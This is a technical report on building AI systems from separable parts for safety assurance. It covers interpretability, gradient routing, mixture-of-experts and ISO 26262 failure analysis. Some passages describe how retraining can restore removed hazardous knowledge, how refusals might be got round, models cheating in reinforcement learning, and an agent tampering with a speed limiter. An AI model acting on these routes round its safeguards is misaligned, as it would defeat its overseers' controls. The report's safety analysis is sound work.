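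One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" to the output, both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it concerns the Gospel writer. Its contribution is simple to describe, but a developer who disabled it to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking would also interfere with its knowledge of the Bible. Facts are spread over many neurons, and one neuron can contribute to many facts, so neither a neuron nor a fact corresponds to a component that a developer can remove.

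Shone and Dunlap also examined public models that had been through "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous material, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, so the models could have passed a test that only asked questions. In related experiments, further training on a new behaviour reused functions that neurons already had. A neuron may therefore keep a recognisable function while that function is used for something new, which makes the fourth test harder to pass than it looks.

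### Dividing up the parameters

Parameter decomposition starts from the network's parameters instead of its activity. The aim is to write the full set of parameters, θ, as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ.

This is easy to do in useless ways. One component could be a completely different network that happens to give the right answers on some inputs, with another component making up the difference so that the total comes out right. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) adds a condition to exclude such cases. For each input, only a few components should be active, and it must be possible to remove the inactive ones partly or wholly, in any combination, without much effect on the output:

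output using (active components + α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + …) ≈ output using θ,

where P₁, P₂ and so on are now the inactive components, and each α can be anything from 0 to 1. In the example, the component that makes up the difference would fail this condition, because adding half of it would spoil the answer.

The original method scores each component's contribution to an output and keeps the highest-scoring ones. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), a later version is more practical because it uses simpler components and learns to predict which ones matter for an input. These methods have recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some that are spread across neurons and layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies the approach to language models and argues that descriptions based on a network's activity have not yet been fully faithful to its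 mechanisms.

Parameter decomposition comes closest to meeting the first test, because its components add up to all of the network's parameters. But those components can include some that nobody understands, so accounting for every parameter does not guarantee a complete explanation. The condition on inactive components is also relevant to the third test. It shows that they do not contribute to a particular output, but it does not limit how active components affect one another.

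The condition is also hard to check. With 40 inactive components, there are about a trillion combinations to remove, even before counting partial removal, so researchers can only test a sample. The results describe only one set of parameters, so after further training the developer would have to show that the new θ still contains the old components.

A different approach is to train the network so that it has fewer connections to explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists weight-sparse training among the methods that aim for interpretability by design. In a weight-sparse transformer, most parameters are zero, so each part connects directly to only a few others. This should make each part's inputs and outputs easier to describe, which would help with the second test. It would not by itself satisfy the third while the parts still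 share a residual stream.

Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued complete decomposition but has made it less of a priority. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted substantially towards work with nearer uses, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of bad behaviour. The team said this work was needed for present-day safety, so the shift is not evidence that decomposition is impossible. But one of the leading groups is now putting less effort into producing the kind of evidence that the first test requires.

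### Proofs about very small networks

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers usually look for one by removing parts and checking on some sample inputs that the output stays about the same. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that the circuit matches the network on every input in a continuous range. If *x* is an image, *G* the whole network and *C* the circuit, they require

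|*C*(*z*) − *G*(*z*)| ≤ δ for every image *z* within a distance ε of *x*.

There are too many such images to test one by one, so Hadad and colleagues join the network to a copy in which every part outside the circuit has a fixed value. They give both the same image and use a verification program to check whether the outputs could ever differ by more than δ.

They tried this on four image networks and compared the proved circuits with circuits found by sampling:

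| Task | Parts in the network | Average parts in a proved circuit | Sampled circuits that matched throughout the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 19.2 | 46.5% |

The proved circuits match throughout the range by construction, and are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. The sampled circuits can generalise badly even to images almost identical to those used to find them. On the taxiing network, more than nine in ten sampled circuits failed to match throughout the range.

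The proofs cover very little of what each network does, because each circuit applies only to three images and small variations on them. When Hadad and colleagues allowed variations five times as large for the handwritten digits, the average proved circuit grew from 15.8 parts to 28.8 of the 31. When they doubled the range for the taxiing network, the average circuit grew to 7.9 of the 8 parts. In both networks, a circuit that had to work over a wider range was nearly the whole network, which makes the fourth test harder to pass, at least for networks with so few parts.

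A proof that one circuit is enough to reproduce a behaviour also doesn't show that it is the only such circuit. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example in which two circuits with no parts in common both reproduce the network's output. To remove an ability, a developer would need to find what they call a blocking set, a set of parts whose removal leaves no circuit that can reproduce the behaviour. They searched the digits network only for blocking sets of up to three parts, which already allows 4,991 combinations of 31 neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which form nearly 900 billion pairs.

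Finding a circuit with verification took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second by sampling. Exact verification also becomes much harder as networks grow, and Hadad and colleagues accept that current verifiers cannot handle the most advanced models.

### How self-repair misleads experiments

Much of the evidence about parts of networks comes from ablation, in which a researcher disables a part and observes what changes. In a language model, other parts sometimes compensate for the disabled one, an effect called self-repair.

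The shared state makes it possible. Suppose that two parts can both raise the model's score for the right answer. Part A acts first and adds 4. Part B reads the residual stream, finds the answer already there, and adds only 1, for a total of 5. If a researcher disables A, B no longer finds the answer in the stream and adds 4 by itself. The score falls from 5 to 4, so the experiment makes A look responsible for 1 point when it normally supplies 4:

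measured effect = A's contribution − B's compensation = 4 − 3 = 1.

This differs from engineered redundancy because nobody designed the backup, so the developer does not know when B will compensate for A or whether both will fail on the same inputs. The backup is also a problem when the developer wants to remove dangerous knowledge. If the model failed a set of test questions after the developer disabled A, the developer might conclude that the knowledge was gone, while B could still supply it in answer to other questions.

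Self-repair differs from what Shone and Dunlap found for facts, where several routes work in parallel all the time. In both cases, disabling one part at a time makes each part look less important than it is.

Ablation can also mislead in the opposite direction. In another of Hadad and colleagues' examples, a network has three parts that each output the value of *x*, for *x* between 0 and 1, and it calculates

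output = *v*₁ − *v*₂ + *v*₃ = *x* − *x* + *x* = *x*.

*v*₁ and *v*₂ only cancel each other out, so disabling both together still gives the right answer. But disabling any one of the three alone gives a wrong answer, which makes all three look essential. Disabling a part by setting its output to zero creates another problem. The part may never output zero in normal use, so the network may behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the part's job.

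Removing parts in combination avoids some of these mistakes. Under the condition used in parameter decomposition, A and B could not both count as inactive, because removing them together would change the output. Another precaution is to replace a part's output with values it could actually produce. Hadad and colleagues can prove that a circuit matches its network whichever of those values the other parts take, but again only for small networks. To rely on ablation in a safety argument for a frontier model, a developer would need to explain which combinations it tried and why the rest did not matter.

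### A network that finds runways

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, May 2026) comes closest to using this research in aviation assurance. It studies a network that helps an aircraft to land. The paper starts from EASA's guidance on machine learning, which calls for monitoring a system's inputs, its outputs and its internal picture of the situation. Methods exist for the first two, and the paper proposes one for the third.

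The network is a vision transformer that finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image, so that other software can work out the aircraft's position. It divides the image into 256 patches and represents each with 384 numbers. Valentin and colleagues broke these representations down into 512 recurring patterns, which they call atoms, using at most eight for each patch. The atoms accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in the sample they checked.

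They then separated atoms that track the runway from atoms that track the style of the picture. The images came from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite photographs. If an atom appeared about equally often in all four, it probably represented something real, such as a runway edge, and they called it "contentful". Atoms concentrated in one or two sources probably represented quirks of those images' style. They set the cutoff at the median, so half the atoms counted as contentful.

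The final step of the network, which turns the descriptions into corner positions, placed 82 per cent of its weight on contentful atoms. This is some evidence that the network relies on the runway rather than on irrelevant details. But a second version, trained from scratch, scored 80 per cent even though its average error was much larger (7.4 pixels compared with 4.4), so the score didn't distinguish the better network from the worse one. Accuracy matters because the runway can be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

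Valentin and colleagues also built a monitor that checks which atoms are active while the network runs. It uses only 34 of the 512 atoms and signals the pilot's system to discard an answer if too few of them are active. Given one image that shows the runway corners and one that doesn't, the monitor scores the image with the corners higher about 96 per cent of the time. This distinction is fairly easy because all four corners lay outside the second kind of image.

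The study does well on the second test, because a certification reviewer can look at the patches that activate an atom and judge whether they show a runway. It does less well on the others. Nearly a tenth of the variation is unexplained, and an atom is a pattern in the network's internal state, not a component that engineers could install or replace. Valentin and colleagues did not disable individual atoms or check whether the same ones appear when the network is retrained, and they leave both to future work. They also note that all four image sources might share a feature such as clear skies, in which case their method would wrongly count an atom representing clear skies as part of the task.

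The monitor is also not an independent check on the network, because it reads the network's own representation of the image. If the network mistakes a straight road for a runway, the runway atoms may be active and the monitor may approve the answer. A monitor with its own camera and method would be less likely to repeat the mistake.

### Understandable, separable and independent

The claims that people understand a part, that it is separable, and that it fails independently are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence. People can understand the neuron that adds "John", but it isn't separable because unrelated facts depend on it. A car maker can unplug a supplier's sealed chip and test the car without knowing how the chip works, so a part can be separable even if the people testing the system don't understand it.

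Two parts can be readable and separate and still fail at the same time. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs had both properties, but some of them contained the same mistakes. The parts of one network have much more in common than those programs did, because they learn at the same time from the same data and read the same internal state.

Suppose a developer did find a removable store of knowledge about dangerous viruses and a separate part that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, and both passed all four tests. The developer might use one list of dangerous topics to decide both what knowledge to remove and which requests to train the model to refuse. If the list left out a virus, the model would still know about it and would answer questions about it.

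## Can separate parts be built into a model by training or architecture?

Developers can build removable parts into a model, and separate teams can train some parts on separate data. But parts made in either way still share attention layers, a starting model or a training run, so nobody has shown that they fail independently.

### Deciding where a network learns

In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. The training program calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error, and then adjusts all the parameters to reduce the error. Gradient routing limits which parameters each example may change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Gradient Routing*. To build a removable store of knowledge about viruses, a developer would:

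1. reserve some neurons in each layer as the virus region, and label the training texts that concern viruses
2. run the whole network on each text and calculate the gradient as usual
3. multiply the gradient by a mask, which for a virus text is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, so that only the region learns from that text
4. delete the region after training.

In symbols, example *x* changes parameter θᵢ by

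−η × *m*ᵢ(*x*) × *g*ᵢ(*x*),

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient, *m*ᵢ is the mask and η sets the size of the step. If every *m*ᵢ is 1, this is ordinary training.

In their largest test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on general web text, so it initially did more damage to general ability. The researchers repaired much of this damage with a little training on general text, then retrained the model on two virology documents. After that, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text, about a tenth of the initial increase, and 0.03 higher on general text.

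### Bigger regions, larger models and missing labels

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) makes the separation stricter by masking the parameter updates themselves, as in the formula above. The original method blocked gradients at the outputs of chosen layers, but some of the learning still reached other parameters. The newer method also switches the region off for some of the general text, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.

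Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. This reduced its general knowledge about as much as training with 5 per cent less compute would have. When retrained on biology, the model took 350 steps to catch up with one that had nothing removed, as did a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model treated with RMU, a conventional unlearning method that scrambles the internal representation of unwanted topics after training, took only 50.

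The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology text, about two-thirds as much as the original training set contained. Gradient routing had therefore left the model with about as little knowledge of biology as if it had never been trained on the subject, but anyone with enough biology text and computing power can still train it on biology.

Routing is more useful when the labels miss some of the dangerous texts, since a developer with perfect labels could leave them all out of training. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a small bilingual model after leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The model's Spanish was then about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. The likely reason is what Cloud and colleagues call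 absorption. Once the region is good at Spanish, the model uses it for unlabelled Spanish too, which leaves less error for other parameters to correct. Spanish is probably an easy case because it has many words that English lacks, whereas dangerous and ordinary biology mostly use the same words.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested more realistic subjects. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can switch each subject's modules on or off for a particular user. With a subject's modules off, the model performed much like one that had never trained on that subject, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Its general ability stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Training five equivalent models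 on filtered data would have taken five times as much compute.

The separation was deliberately incomplete. In the main experiment, half of the training batches on the four subjects also updated the core of the network, because blocking these updates completely makes the model worse at those subjects. Roland and colleagues then left half of the training data unlabelled. With the modules off, the model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through its training. A model trained on data filtered with the same labels did as well as an ordinary model at 85 per cent. Both figures are well above zero, partly because much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is knowledge of ordinary English.

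Their retraining test used only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the ability. They also don't know whether later training stages, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. Anthropic, which took part in the research, calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in any production model.

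Routing can also isolate behaviour. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) confined cheating to a removable add-on in models with up to 8 billion parameters, although their monitor detected only some kinds of cheating.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an attempt that failed, in which repeated passages were routed to separate neurons so that a model's memorised text could be deleted. The model was worse than an ordinary one even before the deletion, and the longer it trained, the more its general performance depended on the neurons meant for deletion. By the earlier tests for a part, the memorised text had a known location but the part was not contained.

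### Why a mixture of experts is not a set of independent parts

Many large models already have components that look separate. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small blocks of neurons, called experts, in place of one large block. A router scores the experts for each token, runs the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs:

*y* = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *g*ₖ*E*ₖ(*x*).

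Here *x* is the layer's input, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of a selected expert and *g*ᵢ is the weight the router gives it. The open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and selects eight per token. Developers use this design mainly to save computation.

The router runs only the highest-scoring experts, so a rise in one expert's score can stop another from running. Suppose it runs two experts per token and scores A at 3.0, B at 2.0 and C at 1.9, so it selects A and B. If a change in an earlier layer raises C's score by 0.2, C replaces B, even if B is working properly and is the expert that recognises dangerous requests. The router therefore resembles the selector between two motor controllers, which generally keeps the original ASIL.

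The experts also share attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. An error in an attention layer reaches every expert in later layers. The experts in a standard model also learn together from the same data, like the other parts of a network.

Roland and colleagues warn that the blocks called "experts" do not reliably come to specialise in recognisable subjects during ordinary training. Ai2, an American research institute, trained its model *EMO* (2026) with a method that encourages experts to form useful groups. A user can run just 12.5 per cent of the experts for a given task with nearly full performance, but this doesn't show that the other 87.5 per cent couldn't do the task too.

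### Moving dangerous knowledge into new experts

The methods so far have to start early in training, before the knowledge spreads through the model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move knowledge that was already in three mixture-of-experts models of roughly 26 to 35 billion parameters.

In each layer, they copied the eight experts most activated by hazardous text relative to general text, and weakened the originals. They then continued training with a form of gradient routing, in which hazardous text could update only the copies and general text only the original experts. Both kinds of text updated the router, which learned to send hazardous text to the copies. Finally, they deleted the copies and applied RMU to the remaining model.

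The table gives scores on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge on which guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU alone, with no new experts | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
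| The same model after further training | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Further training with the new experts in place, then deletion | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

Deleting the experts removed a minority of the knowledge, leaving each model with between 65 and 84 per cent of its score above guessing. RMU caused most of the remaining reduction, but after further training, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 returned almost exactly to their scores before RMU. Deleting the experts therefore accounted for nearly all of the lasting reduction.

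Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, in which the developer does the further training while the new experts are still there to absorb hazardous knowledge. Anyone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the row above is a better guide to what further training by the public could restore. Even that row may understate what an attacker could restore, because the researchers trained on general instructions after removing the life-science material, which is what an attacker would choose to train on.

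Deletion and RMU moderately reduced general ability. Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 82.4 to 77.2 per cent. Across the three models, most of the loss was in biology and health subjects. A developer would expect this, since knowledge of virology and medicine overlaps and a model can't lose much of the first without losing some of the second.

The new experts did hold the missing knowledge. Putting them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 model, with no other change, raised its score from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent. The experts were therefore enough to restore the ability, but the model without them did not reliably lack it.

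### Experts that separate teams train on separate data

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, went further towards independent development, aiming to let organisations contribute to a model without sharing private data. Each organisation starts from the same public model of 7 billion parameters. It copies the model's blocks of neurons to make an expert and trains the copy on its own data, while the public expert and the attention layers stay frozen. It also trains its own row of the router, a list of numbers that determines the expert's score. The developers then assemble the final model by putting the experts side by side and stacking the rows into one router.

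The researchers simulated this with seven data sets, including news, mathematics and computer code. The combined model scored on average 41 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the public model alone. When they removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks.

Shi and colleagues say that removing an expert guarantees complete removal of its data. This is a stronger basis for a safety argument than a test score, because it follows from which parameters the data was allowed to change. But it doesn't guarantee that the model loses the related ability. If the public model was trained on other text about the same subject, it will retain knowledge of that subject.

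The teams can't work in complete isolation either. When Shi and colleagues trained experts without the frozen public model as an anchor, the experts became too different to combine well. The average score was 38.8, compared with 44.4 or more for the versions with the anchor. But the public model that makes the experts compatible is also a possible common cause of failure, because every expert starts with its flaws and takes the output of its attention layers as input.

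Combining private experts also creates new interactions. During training, each router row learns only when to choose its own expert over the public one, and no two private experts run in the same model until somebody assembles it. Shi and colleagues adjust the router's scores to reduce this problem, but an engineer would still want to test the combinations, as with any two components from different suppliers.

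Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the approach to later training, with experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. These experts performed much worse when the shared layers stayed frozen, probably because learning new behaviour requires changes to attention. The researchers therefore let the shared layers change during the later stages, averaged the resulting versions of those layers, and trained a router on examples from all four areas.

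The experts kept most of their skills. The safety expert scored 94.6 on its own, and the combined model scored 94.0. Ai2, where much of the work took place, says developers can upgrade or replace each expert "without touching the others". That is true of the expert's own parameters, but if the new expert's training has changed the shared layers, their average changes too, and the developer also has to retrain the router. A safety case that treated the other experts as unchanged components would leave out both effects.

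Some of the safe behaviour came from outside the safety expert. The initial model scored 51.3 on the safety tests, and the combined model reached 74.9 before the researchers added the safety expert. The other experts had also trained on general instructions, which may explain the rise. The score for ordinary chat fell from 48.9 in the initial model to 38.7 in the final one, although no expert was meant to change it.

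### A proposal to decompose a car's transformer

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, January 2026) applies ASIL decomposition directly to a neural network. It proposes a driving system with a separate encoder for each kind of sensor. Each encoder turns raw data, such as a camera image or the distances measured by a laser scanner (LiDAR), into an internal description. Attention layers merge the descriptions, and decoders turn the result into outputs such as driving commands. If one sensor fails, the others should keep the system working.

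| Conventional safety design | Claimed equivalent | What the paths still share |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant, independent elements | A separate encoder for each sensor | A common internal format that all the encoders must produce |
| A voter or monitor that compares results | Attention layers that merge the descriptions | The merging layers themselves |
| A fallback that continues after a failure | The remaining sensors, feeding the same network | The main transformer and the decoders |

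Kirchner and colleagues compare the separation of the encoders to freedom from common cause failures, but that comparison covers only the first part of each path. A fault in the merging layers, the main transformer or a decoder can spoil the output even if every sensor and encoder is working. Under the rules for ASIL decomposition, these shared parts would normally keep the original ASIL.

Merging also differs from voting, because a voter receives complete answers and can react when they disagree. Suppose the camera path scores a pedestrian 0, the LiDAR path scores the same pedestrian 1, and the network has learned to weight them 90 to 10. The merged score is 0.1, so a system that brakes at 0.5 doesn't brake. A conventional monitor could brake because the two scores disagree, but the merged score doesn't show the disagreement. Real attention layers are more complicated and might learn to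 handle the conflict well, but someone would have to show that they do.

The implementation that Kirchner and colleagues describe has even less separation. It projects the LiDAR measurements onto the camera's image, fills in the gaps, and feeds the combined data to a single image transformer. The two sensors therefore share an encoder and the calibration figures that align them. If those figures are wrong, the system can place a real obstacle in the wrong part of the image. The only separate encoder processes text, such as the driver's requests for directions, which can't replace sensor data about the road.

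Each path would also have to satisfy the original requirement by itself. Kirchner and colleagues expect the system to keep working only if the remaining sensors provide enough information. Some requirements need information that those sensors can't provide. LiDAR, for example, can detect a stationary lorry but not the colour of a traffic light.

The proposal is a concept with no experiments. Kirchner and colleagues leave to future work verifying that the representations are independent, monitoring how the network merges them, and testing whether the system keeps working after realistic failures. ASIL decomposition depends on that independence, so until someone verifies it, the design may make a car more tolerant of a lost sensor but can't justify a lower ASIL for either path.

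### Removing, containing and separately developing a part

The methods differ in which kind of separation they provide:

| Method | Can developers remove a known part? | Is its interaction limited while it is active? | Can teams develop it separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing from the start of training | Yes, for the subjects tested | Some evidence from average scores | No |
| Standard mixture of experts | They can delete an expert, but seldom a known ability | No | No |
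| Moving knowledge into new experts | Partly | No | No |
| FlexOlmo | Yes, for the private data | Some evidence from average scores | Yes, from a shared public model |
| Separately trained experts for later stages | Yes, but they must retrain the router | Some evidence from average scores | Yes, until they merge the shared layers |
| Separate sensor encoders | Untested | Untested | Not part of the proposal |

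The evidence is strongest for removing a part, and a removed part can't interfere with anything. Removal is useful for dangerous knowledge that most users never need, but it doesn't help with a part that has to stay, such as one that detects dangerous requests.

For parts that stay in the model, the best evidence comes from GRAM. Roland and colleagues switched on all four modules at once, a combination never used in training, and the model's performance on virology stayed about the same. That is encouraging, but an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about unusual inputs. In one of Jin and colleagues' models, the experts meant for hazardous biology still received about 20 per cent of the routing weight on general text, so a fault in those experts could affect answers unrelated to biology.

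## Would a split inside or around a frontier model pass a dependent failure analysis?

On present evidence, neither a split between two parts of one frontier model nor a split between two separately trained models would pass a dependent failure analysis. A conventional limiter around the model could pass if engineers can state the hazard as a measurable limit, such as a maximum robot speed, but not if the hazard lies in the meaning of a text. These conclusions are this report's own, not those of a published assessment. We reached them by applying the questions in ISO 26262, which does not cover factory robots or chatbots.

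The analysis considers two hazards. In one, an AI agent makes a robot move dangerously fast near a person. Suppose the requirement is that the robot must not exceed 0.25 metres per second while anyone is within a metre of it. In the other, a model gives a member of the public usable help with a biological weapon, and the requirement is that it must not. A developer could divide either requirement between:

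- two parts of one network, such as a part that plans movements and a part that slows the robot near people, or a removable store of virus knowledge and a part that refuses dangerous requests
- two separately trained models, one of which does the work while the other can block it
- a model and a conventional program or circuit that blocks anything outside fixed limits.

| Arrangement and hazard | Could each element meet the requirement alone? | What do they share? | Could one disturb the other? | Result |
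|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, robot speed | Not shown for either part | Training data and run, internal state, hardware, specification, evaluators | Yes, through the internal state | Fails |
| One network, weapon help | Not shown for either part | The same, including the list of dangerous topics | Yes, while both are in the model | Fails |
| Two models, robot speed | Not shown for either model | Probably training data; often cameras, specification and evaluators | Yes, if one reads the other's messages | Fails |
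| Two models, weapon help | Not shown for either model | Probably training data; often the definition of dangerous help, and evaluators | Yes, because one reads the other's answers | Fails |
| Model and limiter, robot speed | The limiter could | Power, the stated speed limit, perhaps sensors | Engineers can prevent it | Could pass |
| Model and limiter, weapon help | No | The list of forbidden content | Engineers can prevent it | Fails |

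### Two parts of one network

The shared internal state is the main problem for the robot. Suppose the network wrongly represents the area around the robot as empty. The planning part then sets a high speed, and the part that should slow the robot does nothing because it uses the same representation. The layers that produced the error can violate the requirement by themselves, so they would have to keep the original integrity level. Nobody has shown how to develop the layers of a frontier model to such a level.

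The weapon pair is somewhat better because the developer can delete the store of knowledge before release. A prompt that gets past the refusals cannot bring back deleted parameters. But deletion and refusals would each have to meet the requirement alone. The deletion methods tested so far leave some of the ability behind, and further training or a search tool could restore more. Refusals would have to withstand every determined attempt to get round them, and nobody has shown that they can.

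### Two separately trained models

Two models from different companies share no internal state and can run on different hardware. But they were probably trained on much of the same public text, and language models often make the same mistakes.

Car makers have more experience of separating neural networks. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. In one simplified example, a car has stopped between two lanes, and the vehicle ahead of the automated car steers round it. Three channels look for the obstacle, using a camera, radar and LiDAR. The automated car makes an emergency stop if at least two of them request it. Each channel has a neural network trained on its own data set, and engineers check the shared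 training tools for errors that could affect safety.

This is more separation than two language models usually have, but it does not lower the ASIL of any channel. Clause 5.4.4 requires each element to meet the original requirement by itself, and no channel is certain to detect every obstacle, so all three keep the original ASIL B. Werling and colleagues consider this a limitation of the standard, because the vote prevents an error in one channel from reaching the brakes. Their objection is reasonable for faults in a single channel, but a pair of language models would still have to satisfy the rule as it stands.

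Neither model would come close to satisfying it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) puts the error rate of learned classifiers on common tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. The most demanding level in the general industrial standard allows one failure in every 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Classifiers have improved since 2022, but a developer would still need evidence for the particular task.

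A monitoring model can also be too slow. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models in an open-source system that turns a driver's spoken commands into vehicle actions. GPT-5.2 took 3.1 seconds on average, including speech transcription. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds. The models are no longer current, and a small specialised model could respond much faster. But a person walking at 2 metres per second covers about 6 metres in 3.1 seconds, so a robot's monitor would need a guaranteed maximum response time as well as good judgement.

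### Dependent failure analysis for automated driving

A conventional dependent failure analysis looks for causes that would make two elements malfunction. Automated cars more often have problems while working as designed, for example when a camera cannot make out an object in low sun. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, which is covered by ISO 21448, a companion to ISO 26262. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports that insufficiencies make automated driving systems disengage much more often than faults do.

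Several researchers have therefore extended the analysis. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* offers ways to include the technological shortcomings of sensors and algorithms. In *Combining functional safety and SOTIF Analysis using Component Fault and Deficiency Trees*, Zeller puts failures and insufficiencies into the same diagram of causes. Schmid (2021) adapts the proof of independence to vehicles that must keep operating after a failure, and uses formal verification to check the logic that switches to the backup.

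Werling and colleagues measure the dependence. They define a performance figure for each channel, such as the distance at which it detects an obstacle. Experts list conditions that might change the figure, such as the obstacle's size or the weather, and drivers vary these on a test track. The team records the raw sensor data so that it can test later software versions on the same data. It keeps the conditions that affect the figures most, and those that have a weak effect on several channels, since these can undermine the redundancy. For example, radar and LiDAR both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background.

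The team then builds a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend directly on which others. If X₁ to Xₙ are the quantities, their joint distribution is

f(X₁, …, Xₙ) = f(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × f(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ),

where the parents are the quantities that directly influence each one. Engineers can estimate each factor from a smaller data set than the whole would need, then simulate the car to find out how often channels fail together.

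Another of their examples shows how much depends on getting these links right. Three sensors meet 1,000 pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. Allowing for the small sample, the team estimates their chances of missing a pedestrian as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

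It would take about 100,000 encounters to support that figure by testing only the complete system, so the split reduces the data needed by a factor of 100. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) makes the same point about redundant subsystems and adds that the saving exists only if their failures are statistically independent.

Suppose some condition hides the pedestrian from two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000. The vote would then fail about ten times as often as calculated. The engineers would probably miss this, because their sample of 1,000 encounters has about a 90 per cent chance of including no such case.

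The method could suit a robot in a fenced factory area, where engineers can list and vary the conditions. It would be much harder to apply to requests for help with weapons. BMW restricted its system to slow motorway traffic, but a chatbot's users can write anything, and an attacker will look for the conditions in which both models fail.

### A complex channel and a simple checker

The limiter follows an older engineering pattern, in which a complex channel performs the task and a simple one keeps it within limits. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that might turn the steering wheel too hard for the driver to resist. Preventing this is an ASIL D requirement, but a device that limits the steering force can meet it without sensing the road. The car could still drift gently out of its lane, but the driver can usually correct that, so the lane-keeping software normally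 needs only QM.

The robot's limiter could measure speed with its own sensor, detect people with a light barrier, and cut the motor's power when the robot moves too fast. Engineers could test the limiter over the whole range of speeds without knowing why the model had chosen a speed, or even that a model had chosen it.

This arrangement does not need decomposition. The manufacturer can assign the whole requirement to the limiter at the original level and not rely on the model at all. It must then show that the model cannot interfere with the limiter. An agent that can write code or reach the robot's network might try to raise the speed limit, so the limiter should run on separate hardware with settings the agent cannot change. The robot must also stop if the limiter loses power.

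A monitor's simplicity does not justify a low integrity level. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) suggests pairing a hard-to-verify AI component that performs an ASIL D function with a monitor verified to a lower level, such as ASIL B, and a verified way to reach a safe state. Under the pairs ISO 26262 permits, an ASIL B monitor is enough only if the AI component also reaches ASIL B. If the component has no ASIL, the monitor needs ASIL D.

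### What the limiter depends on

Detecting a person may be harder than measuring speed, which needs only a simple sensor. If a light barrier covers the only entrance, the limiter can slow the robot whenever someone crosses the barrier. If the robot takes half a second to slow down and people walk at up to 2 metres per second, the barrier has to be at least 2 metres from the robot to protect the one-metre zone.

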